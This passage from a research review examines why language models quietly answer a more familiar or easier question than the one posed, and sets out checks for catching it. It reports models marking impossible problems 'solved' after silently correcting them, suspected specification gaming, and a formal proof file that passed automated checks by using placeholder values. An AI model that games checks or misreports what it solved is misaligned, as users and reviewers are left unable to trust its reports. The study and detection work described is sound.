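A model has to recognise a familiar question before it can drift towards its familiar version, and wording is an obvious cue. If wording is responsible, changing the words but not the logic should change the result. This happened when Malek and colleagues disguised puzzles and when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant statements to birthday questions. Neither study shows which features of the wording matter, a gap that Fascendini and colleagues also acknowledge in their work on riddles.

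In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) studied the effect of grammar. They collected school maths problems that five small open models had failed. For each one, they found a problem with similar grammar that the model had solved, and had a language model rewrite the failed problem in that form without changing its meaning. They then gave the rewritten problem to the model that had failed the original. On GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 75% to 83% and Mistral's from 48% to 60%. Each model solved between 13% and 32% of the GSM8K problems it had originally failed.

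Williamson and colleagues conclude that models apply familiar strategies to problems with unfamiliar grammar. But rewording the problems also made the sentences simpler, so they may just have been easier for the models to process. The reported scores could only go up, because the calculation added answers that rewording corrected and never subtracted any that it might have spoiled. The link between complicated grammar and failure was also weak on MultiArith, one of the four problem sets. A corrected answer doesn't show that the model had originally substituted a more familiar problem. Establishing that would require checking whether the wrong answer was the right one for such a problem.

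In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues controlled the training, which makes it easier to identify a cause. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, with each kind of fact written in its own grammatical pattern. Facts about countries, for example, always followed the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

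The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had the pattern they had learned, but only 40–51% when it had the pattern of another kind of fact. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when words were replaced with their opposites but the pattern was kept. Neither a larger model nor earlier instruction training removed the effect.

This is clear evidence that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns. It is weaker evidence that they do so unreasonably, because the researchers deliberately kept the sentences neutral. The phrase "has a fundamental association with" doesn't specify a country, so the pattern was often the best clue to which fact they wanted. The study's best-known example, in which a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is also unusual. When the researchers put random words into the learned patterns, the instruction-trained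 models gave the expected answer at most 24% of the time.

Results for models without this special training were mixed. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with synonyms in the usual sentence pattern and 48% with a pattern from elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick scored the same with both patterns, though its scores were low. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the team hopes to study reasoning models next.

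Wording can have a large effect even when the grammar is ordinary. In the test about capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question with a sentence for the model to finish, beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". How often Qwen3-14B gave memorised capitals differed by 95 percentage points between the two. "Of course" suggests that the speaker wants the well-known answer, so a model that responds to the phrase may be following the prompt closely. Results from a single phrasing are therefore a poor basis for claims about how much a model relies on memory.

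### Rewards for giving an answer

Training could also discourage a model from pointing out a problem with a question. Rivin argues that people who rate replies prefer an answer over a clarifying question almost regardless of context, so a model trained on those ratings learns to pick a plausible reading of the question and answer that. Rivin thinks this suits casual conversation but not research mathematics.

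Rivin adds that the format of a reply can have a similar effect. When he required models to fill in a field called "final_answer", they refused less often than with a plain prompt. The field accepted any text, so a model could have written that the question was unanswerable. If he is right, many automated tests suppress the behaviour they should be measuring. But he gives no figures and says he hasn't yet established whether the effect holds across models. He also presents no data on how people rate clarifying questions.

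Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a closely related idea by changing the rewards. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but that reply earned nothing on a solvable problem.

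After this training, the models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of faulty maths problems fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" was rewarded. The same model refused 85% of the faulty problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller maths model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

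In one of the examples, a model made an assumption of its own instead of refusing to answer. In the original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The limit must be 69 and the erased number 7. The altered problem doesn't say that the numbers start at 1, so there are many possible answers. The model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers, presumably because a fraction in seventeenths suggests that 17 remain. It concluded that they ran from 27 to 44 and that the erased number was 37.

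The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 18 numbers isn't in the problem. The model therefore silently substituted a different problem, though not the familiar version, whose answer is 7. Rewarding a model for giving an answer favours any assumption that makes the problem solvable, familiar or not.

The refusal rates are an imperfect measure of silent repair. Only "I don't know" in the required format counted as a refusal, so a model that explained what was missing and then answered for one case would have failed. Some of the retrained models may also refuse too much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the study did not test whether it would also refuse answerable factual ones. Later work rewards more useful replies. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for declining to answer an unanswerable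 question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, while *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards answers that state their assumptions.

It's less clear whether rewards cause models to override conditions they have understood. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models do this more often, but say they did not identify which part of reinforcement learning was responsible. Comparing their pairs of ordinary and reasoning models can't show whether rewards are the cause, because the two models in a pair can differ in many aspects of their training.

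Fouilhé and colleagues also found that later training affected models differently. The instruction-trained Ministral models gave memorised answers 21 points more often than the same models before that training, but the Qwen3 models did so 13 points less often. The reasoning versions of Ministral relied on memory slightly less than the versions without later training. The content of the training seems to matter more than whether a model has had it.

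### Which substitutions each cause can explain

Models often substitute a textbook version partly because textbook versions are so common. The agent in the nuclear physics task, for example, replaced the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations with an equation for one particle in a fixed potential, one of the most common calculations in quantum mechanics. But frequency can't explain the version with 18 numbers on the blackboard, which is no better known than the original problem.

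Memory is the better explanation when a reply closely follows a particular solution, as o1's reply to the altered Linda problem did. It can also explain where the Fibonacci sequence came from in the problem about infertile rabbits, but not why the model considered the infertility condition and then dismissed it. When a model proves an easier reading of an open problem, memory can't explain the proof if nobody has written it down before.

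Wording explains why models do better on disguised puzzles. Frequency and memory can't explain those results on their own, because the model needs some way to connect the prompt with the original puzzle. Wording explains much less when an agent changes a method halfway through a project. The nuclear physics task specified the full equations, so its wording pointed towards the correct method.

Rewards are the best explanation for silent repairs. If an agent's training favoured finished work, rewards may also explain why it switches to a simpler method when it runs out of computing time. They are one possible source of the specification gaming that Feng and colleagues suspect in Aletheia. They don't explain the ordinary failure on an altered puzzle, because the altered puzzle has its own correct answer, and training that rewards correct answers should favour that answer over the old one.

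The hardest case to explain is when a model overrides a stated condition. Competition problems nearly always need a demanding solution, so a model trained on thousands of them might learn to reject easy solutions. That would explain why the small DeepSeek model rejected a plain reading, but it is a guess. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one on competition problems alone and the other with some trivial questions mixed in, much as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable ones.

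## How to find and prevent a changed question

People who use a model usually can't retrain it, but they can word a question carefully, ask for a reply that is easy to check, and test the answer afterwards. Experiments support three precautions, at least for some models: hinting that a condition is unusual, telling the model to list the details of the question, and letting it report that the question is faulty. The other precautions are based on the judgement of people who use models in research, or on reasoning about how the failure works.

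Suppose a mathematician wants the size of the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in which no number is the sum of two different numbers in the set. The familiar version is about "sum-free" sets, which also cannot contain both a number and its double. The numbers from 501 to 1,000 form a sum-free set, because any two of them add up to more than 1,000. No sum-free set is larger, so the answer to the familiar version is 500.

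In the question as posed, the set can also include 500. The only sum that could break the rule is 500 + 500 = 1,000, which doesn't count because it uses the same number twice, so the answer is 501. This question is small enough to check by hand, but the same precautions apply to an open problem.

### Before the model starts

The prompt should define every term that has more than one meaning. Here, "largest" means having the most elements. Missing definitions of this kind led to most of Aletheia's misdirected Erdős proofs.

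The prompt should also name the familiar version and explain how the question differs, preferably with a small example: "This is not the usual sum-free problem. The two numbers must be different, so the set {1, 2} qualifies." In the usual problem, {1, 2} fails because 1 + 1 = 2. The evidence for this step is mixed. Hints about unusual conditions helped some models, but when Jang and colleagues told one model that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, it treated the statement as a typo.

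It's safer to leave the answer you expect out of the prompt, because it can easily steer the model. In *Struggles and Sparks*, a talk about using models daily in mathematical research, Marbach (2026) describes asking a model whether the controls of a sliding vehicle can bring it to any nearby state in an arbitrarily short time. They can, and the model said so each time it used extended reasoning. But when Marbach told it to prove that they can't, it wrote false proofs without reasoning and at the low reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it replied that the claim was false and proved the opposite.

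These are single replies, but they suggest an easy test, which is to ask the model to prove the opposite claim in a separate conversation. If it gives a proof of that too, at least one of the proofs is wrong.

A separate model or person should then check that the question is well-posed. Models raise many false alarms when they do this, so they should have to support their objections. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critic that calls a question ill-posed to demonstrate the problem, for example by giving two incompatible readings or pointing to a critical undefined term.

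An agent that will work on a project for hours needs more preparation. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the researcher and the agent agree on goals and limits before a long run, and that the agent ask for missing information instead of assuming it. In *FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026), the agent writes a certificate with its definitions, its assumptions and a test that could prove its hypothesis wrong.

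Wang compared this method with three others on ten topics. A model judge gave it an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the best alternative. This is weak evidence, because the judge scored qualities that the certificate requires, such as falsifiability. Wang also didn't run the proposed experiments, so the scores can't show whether an agent would have kept to its question.

### While the model works

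The model should restate the question before solving it, then list every condition beside the step that uses it. The best evidence for this is a 2024 test by Lingo and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did much better when told to take each statement literally and list the details. A restatement can reveal that the model misread a condition, but the model can still restate a condition correctly and override it later.

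Listing each condition beside the proof step that uses it is a stronger check. In the example, the word "different" matters at only one step. Suppose the set contains 1,000. The smaller numbers, apart from 500, form 499 pairs that add up to 1,000 (1 and 999, 2 and 998, and so on), and the set can contain at most one number from each pair. It can also contain 500, because the two numbers in a sum must be different. Counting 499 numbers from the pairs, plus 500 and 1,000, gives a maximum of 501. If the largest number in the set is below 1,000, the same argument never gives more than 501. A model that had switched to the familiar version would exclude 500 and have no step to list beside "different".

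An unused condition is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model changed the question. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 initially included an extra hypothesis by mistake, and Aristotle's proof didn't need it. A model can also list a step as using the condition when the step doesn't depend on it, so someone has to read the step.

Software can do part of this check when the question is an optimisation problem. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives an example of choosing which sites to open at the lowest cost. The full problem has a minimum cost of 590. Leaving out the cost of opening sites lowers it to 315, and leaving out the capacity limits lowers it to 565. The solver can label all three results "OPTIMAL" because each is the best solution to the problem it received. Comparing the program given to the solver with a list of required terms shows what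 is missing.

The reply format also matters. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The prompt didn't mention possible faults, but every reply had to include the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

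Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 out of a combined 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model described the fault, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam moving down, although the other data implied it would lift. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside and reported the problem as solved. A careful reader would notice this change, but an automated check of the status alone would not detect it.

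Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. The table shows the results with the old format, then the new one.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
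| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, the models caught nearly every impossible problem, but three of them solved fewer valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 gained nothing overall. Results also varied between runs. With the old format, Opus 5 rejected 12 impossible problems in the retest but 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs, so a single run is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. The benefit was in spotting questions with no valid answer, so it may not carry over to altered questions that do have one.

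### After the model answers

A useful final check is to remove any restatement of the question from the start of the reply, then ask someone who hasn't seen the question to read the reply and write down the question it answers. Otherwise, the reader could just copy the restatement. In the example, a proof that excludes 500 because 500 + 500 = 1,000 clearly answers the familiar version.

The reader can be another model, but it has to be independent. Reed and colleagues recommend using a checker that can't see the first agent's reasoning and is preferably a different model, though they haven't measured how much this helps. Marbach audits proofs in a new conversation but warns that a model may have access to "memories" of earlier conversations. If so, the researcher needs to turn that feature off.

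The wording of the prompt also affects what an audit finds. When Marbach used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report on a 40-page paper, the model recommended acceptance after minor revisions. In response to a page-long prompt that asked about missing assumptions and edge cases, among other things, a model reported that one lemma was incorrect as stated. Marbach suggests running the longer prompt three times and merging the reports, because each run finds slightly different problems. After a few rounds of corrections, the models start to list trivial complaints. This advice comes from one mathematician's experience with one paper.

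The researcher can also remove the unusual condition and ask the question again in a new conversation. Without the word "different", the answer in the example should fall from 501 to 500. If the model answers 500 both times, it probably ignored the condition.

This test works only when the condition affects the answer. If the numbers went up to 1,001 instead of 1,000, the answer to both versions would be 501, so identical replies would not show whether the model had changed the question.

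Each of these precautions would prevent or catch some changes to the example question and miss others:

| Precaution | A change it would prevent or catch | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define the terms | The model looks for the set with the highest total | The model reads "different" and dismisses it as a mistake |
| Name the familiar version | The model recognises sum-free sets and overlooks "different" | The model considers only sets of consecutive numbers |
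| Have someone check the question | The prompt has no upper limit, so the model makes one up | The researcher forgot to write "different", which leaves a well-posed question |
| Ask for a restatement | The model leaves out "different" when it restates the question | The model restates the question correctly, then solves the familiar version |
| Ask where each condition is used | No step of the proof uses "different" | The model lists a step that doesn't need the condition |
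| Have a reader infer the question | The proof excludes 500 because of 500 + 500 | The reply is only "500", with no proof |
| Remove the condition | The model answers 500 with and without it | The model considers only consecutive numbers and answers 501, then 500 |

In the last case, both numbers are correct, but the model hasn't shown that no other kind of set is larger. A reader who inferred the question from the proof would notice this. For a quick question, it's probably enough to name the familiar version and ask the question again without the unusual condition. All seven precautions are worth taking for a result that someone plans to publish.

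### Measuring how often a model substitutes

To measure how often a model substitutes the familiar question for the one it was given, a researcher needs three versions of each question: the original, an altered version and a disguised version. In one original from Jang and colleagues' instructions for writing altered questions, the task is to find the largest whole number below (√7 + √5)⁶, which is 13,535. In the altered version, the model must first round each square root down, so the sum is 2 + 2 and the answer is one less than 4⁶, or 4,095. A disguised version might describe a surveyor who finds the side lengths of two square fields, with areas of 7 and 5 square kilometres, and rounds each length down to a whole kilometre before adding them.

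In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 100 such questions in all three versions. It gets 95 of the originals right, 60 of the altered versions and 85 of the disguised ones. Of its 40 wrong answers to the altered versions, 30 match the answer to the original.

The model scores 35 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. It scores 25 points higher on the disguised versions than on the altered ones, and since both have the same logic, that difference is the best estimate of how much the familiar wording hurts. The other 10 points of the drop must have another cause, such as the altered logic being harder for the model. The 25-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 14 points, depending on how often the model gets both versions of a question wrong, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

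The 30 matching answers suggest that the model substituted the familiar version about 30% of the time, with a 95% interval from 22% to 40%. This estimate could be too high if some answers match by coincidence. A model is very unlikely to answer 13,535 by accident, but if the questions have yes-or-no answers and the change reverses the correct one, every wrong answer will match the original answer. The researcher can check for coincidental matches by counting how many of the 15 wrong answers to the disguised versions also match.

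The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 60 correct answers may use reasoning from the original question. Someone has to read the replies to find these answers and to check that the model changed the question without saying so.

These figures can't show whether the model missed the altered condition or noticed it but answered the familiar version anyway. They also can't show how often the model changes questions in everyday use, where few questions resemble altered puzzles, or in research, where an open problem has no known answer to match.

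The comparison is also valid only if the disguised versions have the same logic as the originals. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, had one model rewrite maths problems and another check the results. The checker kept 95.8% of the rewrites, but a model from a different company later accepted only 86% of those that were supposed to be equivalent. If 14 of the 100 disguised questions had different logic, they could account for nearly all of the model's 15 errors on the set.

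Habibullah and colleagues also used computer algebra to prove that some edited problems were equivalent to the originals. A manual check of 20 samples found no mistakes. However, these edits changed only the formulas, not the surrounding text, so they wouldn't disguise a famous puzzle. A person should therefore solve each disguised version and compare its logic with that of the altered question.

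Another problem is that models can learn the style of the disguised versions if a single prompt is used to write them all. In the same study, a search model trained on rewrites from a benchmark's own prompt scored 45 points higher on the benchmark's easiest level than one trained on the computer-checked pairs. Its lead was less than 10 points on real problems that had appeared in two languages.

### Auditing a formal statement

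The methods for checking that a Lean statement asks the intended question come mostly from the practice of large projects, not from controlled experiments.

The audit starts by comparing the statement with its source. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. One agent checks that the target theorem, the formal statement and a plain mathematical version stored in the Lean file all have the same hypotheses, definitions and conclusion. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the file. The agents that write the proofs can't change the statements they have to prove, so they can't switch to easier ones.

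The system proved all seven target theorems from two papers. In its longest run, it recorded 32 defects. In 26 of them, the paper's argument was sound but the Lean file had departed from it. The other six were gaps in the paper itself.

An earlier version of the system spent about 12 days on one of the papers without proving any of its main theorems. The agent that repaired the Lean file didn't have access to the paper and invented steps that weren't in it. The new version, which had access, finished in about three days. But Zhang and colleagues had also changed the rules for when an agent could give up on a proof, so access to the paper may not explain the whole improvement.

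Testing a formal statement on small cases can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss when reading it. In the example about sums, a correct formal statement should give a maximum of 2 for the numbers 1 and 2, while the familiar version gives 1. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* write such tests for new definitions, and tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. One faulty definition required the growth of a group to be at most C × nᵈ for every whole number n. This limit is too strict when n is 0 and d is positive, because it equals zero, so the corrected definition applies it only from n = 1.

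The auditor should also look for trivial solutions. Erdős Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by a certain margin. (Here n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The source left out an upper limit on a + b, so you can set a = n, which makes both products n! × b!, and then make b as large as necessary. The corrected statement keeps a + b close to n.

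Lean's conventions can also create trivial solutions. Lean assigns the value 0 to the sum of a series of real numbers that doesn't converge, so an upper bound on a sum in one of LeanMarathon's statements held even when the series diverged. LeanMarathon then added a condition requiring the series to converge.

Automatic provers help to find changed questions, and the Formal Conjectures team has them try to disprove statements as well as prove them. After any claimed solution to an open conjecture, the team also checks by hand that the statement matches the intended problem.

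Experts are needed to spot assumptions that mathematicians rarely write down. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f(n) of degree k is "(k−2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). Several attempts to formalise the problem showed that it needed more conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two.

An expert also has to read the definitions behind a statement, because a file can pass every automatic check without proving anything meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues tried to formalise a recent disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, Lean's library lacked most of the number theory the proof needed. The system represented a number field, which is central to the proof, with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed the automatic checks, but that step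 proved nothing about actual number fields.
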